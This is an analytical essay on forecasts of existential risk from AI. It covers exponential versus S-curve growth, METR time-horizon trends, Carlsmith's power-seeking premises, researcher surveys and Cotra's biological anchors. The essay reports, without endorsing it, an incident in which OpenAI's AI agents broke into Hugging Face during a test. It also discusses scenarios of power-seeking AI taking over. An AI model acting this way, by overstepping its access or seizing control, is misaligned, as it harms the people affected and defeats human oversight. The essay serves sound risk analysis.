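# Forecasts of existential risk from AI over the next ten to fifty years, and the objection that growth must slow

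## The forecasts and the objection

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some researchers and forecasters think that artificial intelligence poses such a risk, and many of them attach dates to it. They base these dates largely on how fast AI has improved so far, assuming that the rate will continue. Their estimates have typically covered periods of ten to fifty years, though some prominent forecasters now put the danger only a few years away or less. A standard objection is that growth that looks explosive at first meets a limit, slows and levels off, and that AI progress will do the same before AI becomes dangerous.

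### Two shapes of growth

Exponential growth means growth by the same factor in each equal period. Money in a savings account at 7% annual interest grows this way. The balance doubles about every ten years (its doubling time), whether it is a hundred dollars or a million. A thousand dollars becomes about two thousand in ten years and about 29,000 in fifty.

An S-curve (or "sigmoid") starts out looking like exponential growth. When a new disease spreads, for example, each patient infects several others, and the total number of people who have caught it climbs exponentially until most of the people a patient meets have already had it. Then the climb slows, and it stops when almost nobody is left to infect. The curve's ceiling is the level at which it flattens. Its inflection point is the moment it stops steepening, when new cases per day peak. A plateau is a lasting stretch of hardly any growth.

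The standard formula for this shape is the logistic curve, on which the inflection point falls at half the ceiling. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecasting consultant Theodore Modis explains that the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. Early on, nearly all the growth remains, so the second factor barely changes and the curve is almost exponential. Modis calculated that when an S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% higher, but at the inflection point it is twice as high. Early data therefore provide very little basis for telling the two curves apart, and most of the disagreement about AI trends comes from that.

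### What forecasters measure

The most straightforward trend is in compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. But compute is an input, and the forecasts depend on what AI systems can do with it.

For that, forecasters rely heavily on a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls it the most famous chart in AI. It shows the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes half the time. METR estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% (or to 80%, for a stricter version).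 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon does not mean that the AI can work alone for two hours. The tasks are also mostly self-contained pieces of programming, machine learning and cybersecurity with clear criteria for success, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that the AI can do whatever a person can do in two hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In Lee's list, the horizon rises from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is about seven and a half doublings in 35 months, or one every four to five months. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, but even 5 hours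 would imply a doubling time under six months. Around then, METR began to run out of tasks hard enough to test the models, and it now calls any value above 16 hours unreliable.

The other relevant measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It combines scores from benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single scale of general capability. By mid-2026, Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks. The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful.

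Unlike the index, any single benchmark has a maximum score of 100%. Progress on every benchmark therefore follows something like an S-curve even if the models keep improving without slowing down, so a flattening benchmark is poor evidence that the models have reached a plateau.

Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, raises the related quibble that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale, since exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For example, when Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so the same progress could appear as a steady climb on the index and as exponential growth in the time horizon. Anyone who claims that AI is growing exponentially or levelling off therefore has to name the measure.

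### The forecasters' claim

The basic argument for existential risk from AI has three steps: AI capability is growing fast, growth at this rate will produce systems within decades that could overpower or outmanoeuvre humanity, and nobody can be confident of controlling such systems. The S-curve objection disputes the second step, which infers a future level of capability from a measured rate of growth. It doesn't address the third. To support the third step, forecasters can cite an incident of July 2026, when OpenAI discovered only after the fact that its own AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test.

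An older idea strengthens the middle step. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". If that happens, growth will be faster than today's rate suggests.

Until recently this was a matter of argument alone. Then, from August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. It saw no major obstacle in algorithms,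 compute or data for the next twelve months, but said it had no confidence in this finding. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published version, so outsiders cannot check much of the analysis.

Readers have interpreted it very differently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI in the way Good described, less than a year off, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than the extrapolated charts imply, and that the gap is widening. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because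 METR's tasks are cleaner than real work, and METR itself reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam's evidence counts against the most aggressive dates, but he describes slower growth than forecast rather than a plateau.

### The objection in two versions

The general version of the objection is that every exponential ends. No process can grow forever in a finite world, so AI progress must slow too. This is true in the long run, and forecasters do not deny it. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post against this use of S-curves, grants that the slogan is "technically true" and objects only to the conclusion people draw from it. The slogan doesn't specify when progress will slow or how capable AI will be by then, so it is consistent with AI stalling next year and with AI stalling far beyond any human ability.

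The specific version of the objection is that a particular input will run short: chips, electricity, money, training text, or ideas that researchers can still find without extraordinary effort. It includes an estimate of how much is left and how quickly AI developers are using it up. This makes it a much better argument, because people can check the claim and may find that it is false.

Suppose AI uses 1% of some fixed supply, and its use doubles every year. The supply runs out in under seven years. The objector's best point is that exponential growth quickly exhausts a reserve that looks ample, so a thirty-year extrapolation that ignores supplies is probably nonsense. Now suppose the objector has underestimated the supply by a factor of a hundred. The supply then lasts less than seven years longer, but use grows another hundredfold in that time. An objector who is only a few years off about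 when growth must stop can therefore greatly underestimate the level that use will reach.

### Where the objection comes from

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the logistic curve in 1838 to describe populations that cannot keep multiplying because their resources are limited. Biologists adopted it for animals in a confined space, and medical researchers adopted it for epidemics. In 1971 J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry applied it to the spread of new technologies, and business forecasters have used it ever since.

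Most of these uses have a natural ceiling. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, and a product cannot win more than all the buyers, so a forecaster who knows the size of the population knows the ceiling before collecting any data. Nobody knows how capable a machine physics allows. The curve has an excellent record on problems where the ceiling is known, but the objection applies it to AI capability, where this most important number is missing.

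When forecasters first applied the curve to AI, they were trying to predict the "singularity", a supposed point at which machine intelligence moves beyond human control or understanding. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea and put the date at about 2045. He expected the 21st century to bring about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the then-current rate. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reprinted this claim alongside an early rebuttal.

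Modis criticised Kurzweil's book in 2006. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) gave what he considered his simplest and most fundamental argument, that every real exponential is the early part of a logistic curve. Kurzweil had already accepted that his trends would eventually level off, but he thought this would happen so long after the singularity that it made no difference. He also thought that when one technology levelled off, another would take over. Modis answered that such a chain of small S-curves is part of a larger S-curve, which levels off too. He may well be right, but we would still need to know when the larger curve levels off.

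Kurzweil had written of technologies nearing the "knee" of their curves, where growth starts to look explosive. Modis points out that a true exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the chart is rescaled. He therefore redefined the knee as the moment when growth begins to have a serious impact on society. He estimated from American oil production, the number of transistors on a chip and world population that it comes at 7% to 13% of the ceiling. That would leave only a 7- to 14-fold increase, too little for a singularity.

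If the knee for AI was at GPT-4, when the time horizon was 4 minutes, the rule puts the ceiling below one hour. GPT-5 reached about three hours. Modis could reply that the knee came later, and perhaps it did, but then we cannot use the rule to find the ceiling until we know where the knee is, and the shape of the curve does not tell us.

The rebuttal in The Dish came from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves, who published it in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. It is an early case of the specific version of the objection, with understanding as the scarce resource. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen held that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. He thought all three unlikely by 2045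 because of a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be, so progress slows.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, objected that Allen offered no measurements. Slow progress and a long distance to go do not show that researchers will miss a particular date. Later events also fit his argument poorly. Today's systems were built from scratch, an approach on which he thought AI research had far to go, and their builders did not need the detailed science of the brain that his brake mostly slowed. His date is still nearly two decades away, so he could yet prove right about human-level AI.

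### What would settle it

In a 2016 essay, Walsh rejects the singularity but still predicts that AI will surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He argues that the returns from self-improvement diminish. If a system's first redesign adds half its original intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the redesign before, the system can improve itself forever without doubling its original intelligence. Even if growth slows, dangerous systems can still arrive within the period the forecasts cover.

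The dispute depends partly on when and how sharply growth slows. A milder slowdown may only delay a dangerous system. If such a system is five doublings away, it would arrive in about three years with a doubling time of seven months and in about six years with a doubling time of fourteen months, both well under ten years.

It also depends on the level at which growth stops. Walsh saw no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the maximum, or that the maximum is far above it. A ceiling ten times the 12-hour time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would mean tasks of about three working weeks, and a ceiling a thousand times that horizon would mean tasks of about six working years. The early part of the curve would look almost the same in both cases.

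The objection also depends on the point at which AI becomes dangerous, and on whether the limit on growth is below that point. The general version of the objection assumes that it is, without argument.

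## How estimates of risk over decades are put together

Most forecasters who estimate existential risk from AI multiply two probabilities, explicitly or implicitly. These are the chance that sufficiently capable AI will exist by a given date (the arrival probability) and the chance of a catastrophe if it does (the conditional risk). Only the arrival probability depends directly on trends in compute and capability. The conditional risk depends on whether engineers can control such systems and, if they can't, on what companies and governments do.

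People can agree about one of these and disagree widely about the other. The commentator Prakash Narayanan expects AI to start improving itself within a year and thinks it may already be smarter than any individual human. Yet in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate with Shapira, he put the risk of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". His reason doesn't depend on growth following an S-curve. He argues that somebody has to pay for every data centre, so the market will keep any one AI from taking control of the future.

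The philosopher Toby Ord made the simplest well-known estimate. In *The Precipice* (2020) he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at one in ten. He explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that year that he had multiplied about a 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century by about a 20% chance that it then loses control of its future. He still gave 10% in October 2023.

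### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the same kind of calculation in far more detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. The systems must also be able to make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

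| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
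| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for feasibility is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's investigations and expert opinion. He did not argue for the number, and he invited readers to substitute their own. The S-curve objection applies only to this premise, which is the one he defends least.

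He puts the chance of strong incentives at 80%, because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for so many tasks. The other 20% mostly covers the possibility that they aren't so widely useful, and that collections of specialised systems do those tasks instead.

The 40% estimate for the difficulty of building safe systems reflects two opposing considerations. Developers train AI by selecting for behaviour they can measure, without directly controlling or understanding its objectives, so unintended objectives may survive training. But developers also have strong reason to look for problems before release, and training heavily against visible power-seeking might remove much of it.

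If safe systems turn out to be much harder to build, Carlsmith thinks serious failures become likely, because the least cautious developers will deploy unsafe ones and put pressure on the rest. But he also expects warning signs beforehand, and nobody wants to be responsible for a trillion-dollar accident. He puts the chance that such failures end in humanity's disempowerment at less than half, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far from losing control of the world, and societies often correct their mistakes after a disaster. In the last premise, he allows a small chance that a future under AI control would be good.

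Dividing the total by the 65% gives a conditional risk of about 8%. On Carlsmith's numbers, even someone certain that these systems will exist by 2070 should expect that humanity will probably avoid an existential catastrophe from AI. If the systems are less likely to arrive by then, the total risk falls in proportion.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises. Greater confidence in AI progress can't explain the whole increase, since raising the first premise to 100% gives only 8%. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of the others.

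Small errors compound quickly when probabilities are multiplied. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by ten percentage points gives a total of 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives under 2%. Carlsmith's own low and high values produced results from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Carlsmith also discusses whether long chains of premises bias the answer. People are reluctant to give any single premise a probability near 100%, so each extra premise tends to push the product down. They may also fail to imagine properly what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true. But people can overlook how many separate things have to go wrong when an argument is short. Carlsmith reworked his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5% again. This is weak confirmation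 because, as he says, he was already used to his first set of numbers.

Carlsmith's 5% also excludes catastrophes that a power-seeking AI could cause even if one of the premises is false. He would add a percentage point or two for these. He doesn't count catastrophes in which people use obedient AI to do terrible things.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys usually ask for a final probability without specifying how respondents should reach it. AI Impacts has run the largest series, surveying AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

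The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high answers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

This question sets no deadline, so a researcher who expects dangerous AI in 2040 and one who expects it in 2100 can both answer 10%. Slower growth is therefore no reason to lower the answer, unless growth stops for good before AI becomes dangerous. In 2023 the organisers also asked about the next hundred years, and the answers had a mean of 14.4% and a median of 5%.

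AI Impacts also asked the same researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the respondents together gave this a 50% chance by 2061. That year became 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. So the median risk has risen and the expected date has moved closer, although the 2024 answers were 21 months old when they were published.

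The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about nearer events. The participants argued in teams for months and then gave probabilities. The median AI expert thought there was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, about an eighth of the experts' figure, and the discussions barely narrowed the gap. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives "near 3 per cent" as the tournament's result, but that is only the AI experts' median.

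The Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, and its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May of that year. Respondents forecast when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defined as an AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. That implies a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

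The superforecasters' median date was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. These forecasters are different people from those in the 2022 tournament, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if superforecasters in general expect AGI as soon as experts do and still worry much less about extinction, most of their disagreement must be about how likely extinction is if AGI is built, and better growth curves will not resolve that.

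In late spring the Institute also asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg, in an article that Insider.gr relayed in Greek, called the Institute's surveys the best attempt it knew of to answer such questions. Bloomberg wrote that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and added "probably not, but the odds remain worryingly high".

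### The short forecasts of 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026), he put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He presented the numbers as subjective beliefs and said he had no model that could produce precise or stable ones.

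Two months later, Christiano (2026) sounded more worried. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of public lectures, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and nobody can stop them. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thought the odds would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes caution will make them much lower.

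The coin flip therefore depends on a condition that headlines tend to omit. Christiano was more exact in a podcast interview, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He put the danger over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them much. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year if there is no slowdown. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the last two figures put his conditional risk above 30%, compared with Carlsmith's original 8%.

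The expected dates have changed much more than the estimated risk, though. In 2023 Christiano put the chance that powerful AI, whenever it was built, would lead to an AI takeover at about 20%. By September 2026 he thought the risk was about the same size but that most of it fell within the next three years. He says his most obvious past error was to expect slower progress. He bases the latest change on two pieces of evidence about growth: AI's performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and METR's report that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

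This leaves a three-year forecast open to the S-curve objection, but it also makes the objection harder to defend, because growth would have to slow very soon. Christiano accepts that growth must slow eventually. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing "really no evidence" that it will slow in the next four years, and he thinks another ten years of progress reasonably likely.

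Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind today's AI, has also shortened the period his estimates cover. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports his December 2024 estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. In 2024 he had said that his own impression was above 50%, and that he reached 10% to 20% by allowing for the views of people who disagreed with him. A published estimate can therefore depend a good deal on other people's estimates.

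Some people who take the danger seriously doubt the shortest timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will lose control during 2027, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

### Why so much of the risk falls ten to fifty years out

Advanced AI must exist before it can cause a catastrophe, so a forecaster's probability of catastrophe is spread over the years in much the same way as their probability of the AI's arrival, with some delay. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives. The cumulative risk is then 2.5% by 2027, 5% by 2034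 and 7.5% by 2045, with up to another 2.5% afterwards.

The broader groups expect later arrival. AI Impacts' date of 2042 is sixteen years away, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts chose 2050, which is twenty-four years away. Anyone who starts from those dates will put much of the risk between ten and fifty years from now. (How forecasters calculate such dates is a subject of its own.)

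Deploying a capable AI also takes time. Alexander thinks it more likely than not that at least three years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them. Carlsmith's route to disaster also requires people to deploy the systems widely and then fail to correct them. An AI that seized power straight from the laboratory could skip most of this process, and Christiano's short forecasts allow for something close to that.

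Alexander's dates have a long tail because he allows for obstacles. AI might need a kind of memory or continuous learning that developers can't supply, or find it harder to improve at the top of the human range, where there is less training data. A shortage of compute around 2028 could also slow research more than he expects. He allows for dates after 2045 because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything" and because he has some respect for intelligent people who expect AI to develop like any other technology, but he names no particular obstacle for that period. His estimate therefore already includes the possibility of a plateau, and an objector who wanted to change it would have to show that a plateau deserves well over a quarter of the probability.

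Forecasters choose end dates partly for convenience. Carlsmith picked 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. Others choose 2100 or a period of 100 years. A longer period gives a higher total risk even if the risk per year is the same. For example, a steady risk of 0.5% a year amounts to about 5% over ten years and 22% over fifty.

### Objections to the numbers

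Most of these forecasts can't be scored for decades, and if the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score them. If it doesn't, the outcome will provide little evidence about which forecast was right. Suppose someone thinks the tournament's AI experts, at 3%, and its superforecasters, at 0.38%, are equally likely to be right. If humanity reaches 2100 without an AI extinction, this person should lower the chance that the experts were right from 50% to 49%. Short forecasts are only slightly easier to test. Three years without a takeover would reduce confidence in a 15% forecast, against a rival forecast of 1%, from 50% to 46%.

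Forecasters reply that they can be scored on nearer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asks for specific predictions and tracks their accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters more than experts. More forecasts can be scored soon. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey, gives at least a 50% chance to several milestones by 2028, including an AI building a payment-processing website from scratch. Christiano's one-in-three forecast for superintelligence can be checked in November 2027.

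This is a fair answer for the arrival probability. But a forecaster can be right about every benchmark and still be wrong about whether people can control the systems. The most relevant evidence on control comes from failures short of catastrophe, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and there have been too few of them so far to test an estimate like 8%.

Carlsmith defends giving numbers on more modest grounds. A phrase like "significant risk" can mean almost anything, but two people who write 5% and 50% know that they disagree and can go through the premises to find out where. He also argues that if we care about the future, our actions now are bets on how it will go, whether or not anyone writes down the odds.

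The answers also change with the wording, and the effect on dates is large. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when every occupation would become fully automatable. In the 2024 survey, the year with a 50% chance was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, though the two events sound nearly the same. Carlsmith's 2070 falls midway between those dates, so the same group's answers could support a high or a low probability of arrival by then. DailyAI reported a larger gap in the previous survey, between 2047 and 2116. The organisers say they don't know why the difference is so large. The answers also change over time. IFLScience quotes the finding that expected dates came forward by 13 to 48 years, depending on the phrasing, in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey.

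Answers to the risk question vary less with its wording. AI Impacts asks it in several ways, and in 2024 the mean answer was 18.3% for the main version and 18.2% for the three versions together. All of these versions concern outcomes on the scale of extinction, but estimates from different projects often concern different events. In a study by researchers at MIT, 272 experts judged 18 out of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. As IDM explains, a catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The $100 billion threshold is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, which is itself well short of an existential catastrophe, so the MIT figure is not comparable to Ord's one in ten.

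The third complaint is that researchers who worry about AI are more likely to answer surveys about it. AI Impacts' 2024 survey had a response rate of 10%, and 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. If none of the researchers who ignored the invitation would have agreed, then only about 5% of those invited hold that view. This extreme case isn't very plausible, but the response rate alone can't rule it out.

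AI Impacts drew up its list of invitees from publication records, so it didn't select people for their views on extinction risk. Pessimists don't seem to have dominated the responses either. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate the method, partly because her team had described it too briefly. Some of the bias may even be towards optimism. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used, and some of the starkest warnings of 2026 came from their current and former employees.

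Selection is a more serious problem for the estimates by individuals and specialists. Carlsmith says that the people he discusses these questions with most are heavily selected for concern about them, and that he probably can't fully correct for this. In a February 2026 survey of leaders in the field of existential risk, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of studying it. The superforecasters have no such stake, but they earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and so far they have predicted the pace of AI less accurately than the specialists.

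## How trends in computing become dates for advanced AI

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster needs to know how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving, and how capable it must become to count as advanced. Researchers can roughly measure the first two, but the third is mostly guesswork because nobody has built such a system yet. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report measures the remaining gap in compute. Forecasters who extrapolate METR's chart measure it in hours of human work, and the AI Futures Project has come to rely on how much AI speeds up the people developing it.

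### Biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started her estimate of the compute required from the human brain, the only known working example of general intelligence.

A brain performs very roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, and a 32-year-old has lived about 10^9 seconds. If an AI could learn as efficiently as a person, training it would therefore take about 10^24 FLOP, before adjustments. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that year, took about a third of that to train. At the other extreme, developers might have to repeat all the computation that animal nervous systems have done since neurons evolved, which Cotra put at about 10^41 FLOP. She gave the lifetime estimate a weight of 5% and the evolutionary estimate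 10%.

Cotra gave 65% of the weight to estimates in between. These assume a neural network that does about as much calculation per second as a brain, and work out how much training it would need. The answer depends heavily on how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well. An AI that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but one that has to run a project for weeks first can need hundreds of thousands of times as much compute for each piece of feedback. Cotra gave another 10% to an estimate based on the size of the human genome, and kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors applied.

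She then asked when anyone could pay for this. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years after that. From these assumptions she calculated, for each future year, the probability that the biggest affordable training run would be big enough. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

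Both dates now look late to most people who follow the subject, though it is too early to judge a median of 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, attributes this mainly to the rate of algorithmic progress. In the comments, a defender of the report says everything else was more or less correct. Cotra had used the only existing study of algorithmic progress, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI, then deliberately assumed somewhat slower progress than they found.

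The forecast depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose that advanced AI requires ten billion times the compute of today's largest training run. If prices and budgets change as Cotra assumed, and algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, developers need about 26 years to meet it. They need about 20 years if the requirement halves every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown found, and about 14 if it halves every eight months, the rate that Epoch AI later estimated for language models. So even if Cotra had used Hernandez and Brown's rate unadjusted, she would have removed only about half of the 12-year difference between her assumption and Epoch's estimate.

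Another commenter suspects that the error wasn't an accident, and that social pressure more or less determined Cotra's conclusion in advance. If she had got algorithmic progress right, the commenter argues, she would have adjusted something else to keep the answer respectable. The commenter points out that her 2022 update lists about five reasons for earlier dates, and none is simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra herself wrote that the changes came mostly from thinking and talking with people, rather than from events. The defender replies that she had little freedom to choose a different rate when only one study existed. That is enough to explain her choice of rate, but it doesn't rule out social pressure on the other inputs, and it's hard to think of evidence that would.

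Cotra capped spending at about 1% of a large country's economic output and assumed that improvements in hardware and algorithms would level off too. Her forecast therefore already accounted for much of the S-curve objection, but it still appears to have been too slow, because she underestimated how fast one of these trends would rise before levelling off.

She now works at METR, and has repeatedly had to revise her forecasts in the same direction. In a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she wrote that the forecasts she made on 14 January for AI software engineering in 2026 already felt "much too conservative" a month later. By November she was saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). This is a weaker claim than a forecast, but the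 date is much earlier than 2050.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

Forecasters can use METR's chart to extrapolate capability over time without considering compute. This requires two separate fits, which people often treat as one.

The first fit produces one AI model's time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe METR's original formula:

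log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, p is the AI's chance of completing it, α reflects how able the AI is, and β is how steeply its success falls with each doubling of task length. The 50% time horizon is the t at which the right-hand side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. This is a logistic curve of success against task length, so it doesn't build an S-curve or an exponential into progress over time.

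For the second fit, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and draws a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per year. The release dates play no part in the first fit, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, so the roughly straight line is a finding about the data, and they don't dispute it. But the line only describes past models, and a forecaster who extends it has to give a reason to expect it to continue.

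The doubling time depends on which models are included in the trend line. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), published in August, found faster doubling in 2025 than in 2024. Five months later, METR (2026) published a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and recalculated the trend since 2024 on both the old tasks and the new ones.

| Models included | Doubling time | Source |
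|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | METR's 2025 paper |
| 2024 | about 185 days (6.1 months) | Greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days (4.4 months) | Greenblatt |
| Since 2024, old task suite | 109 days (3.6 months) | METR |
| Since 2024, new task suite | 89 days (2.9 months) | METR |

The acceleration is probably real, since every later window gives a shorter doubling time than the full series, but its size is much less certain. Changing the tasks alone shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time by 20 days, and METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The shorter windows also contain few models, so one unusually good release can change the estimated trend. Greenblatt had thought that a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was reasonably plausible, but GPT-5, which came out that month, fell well short of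 it.

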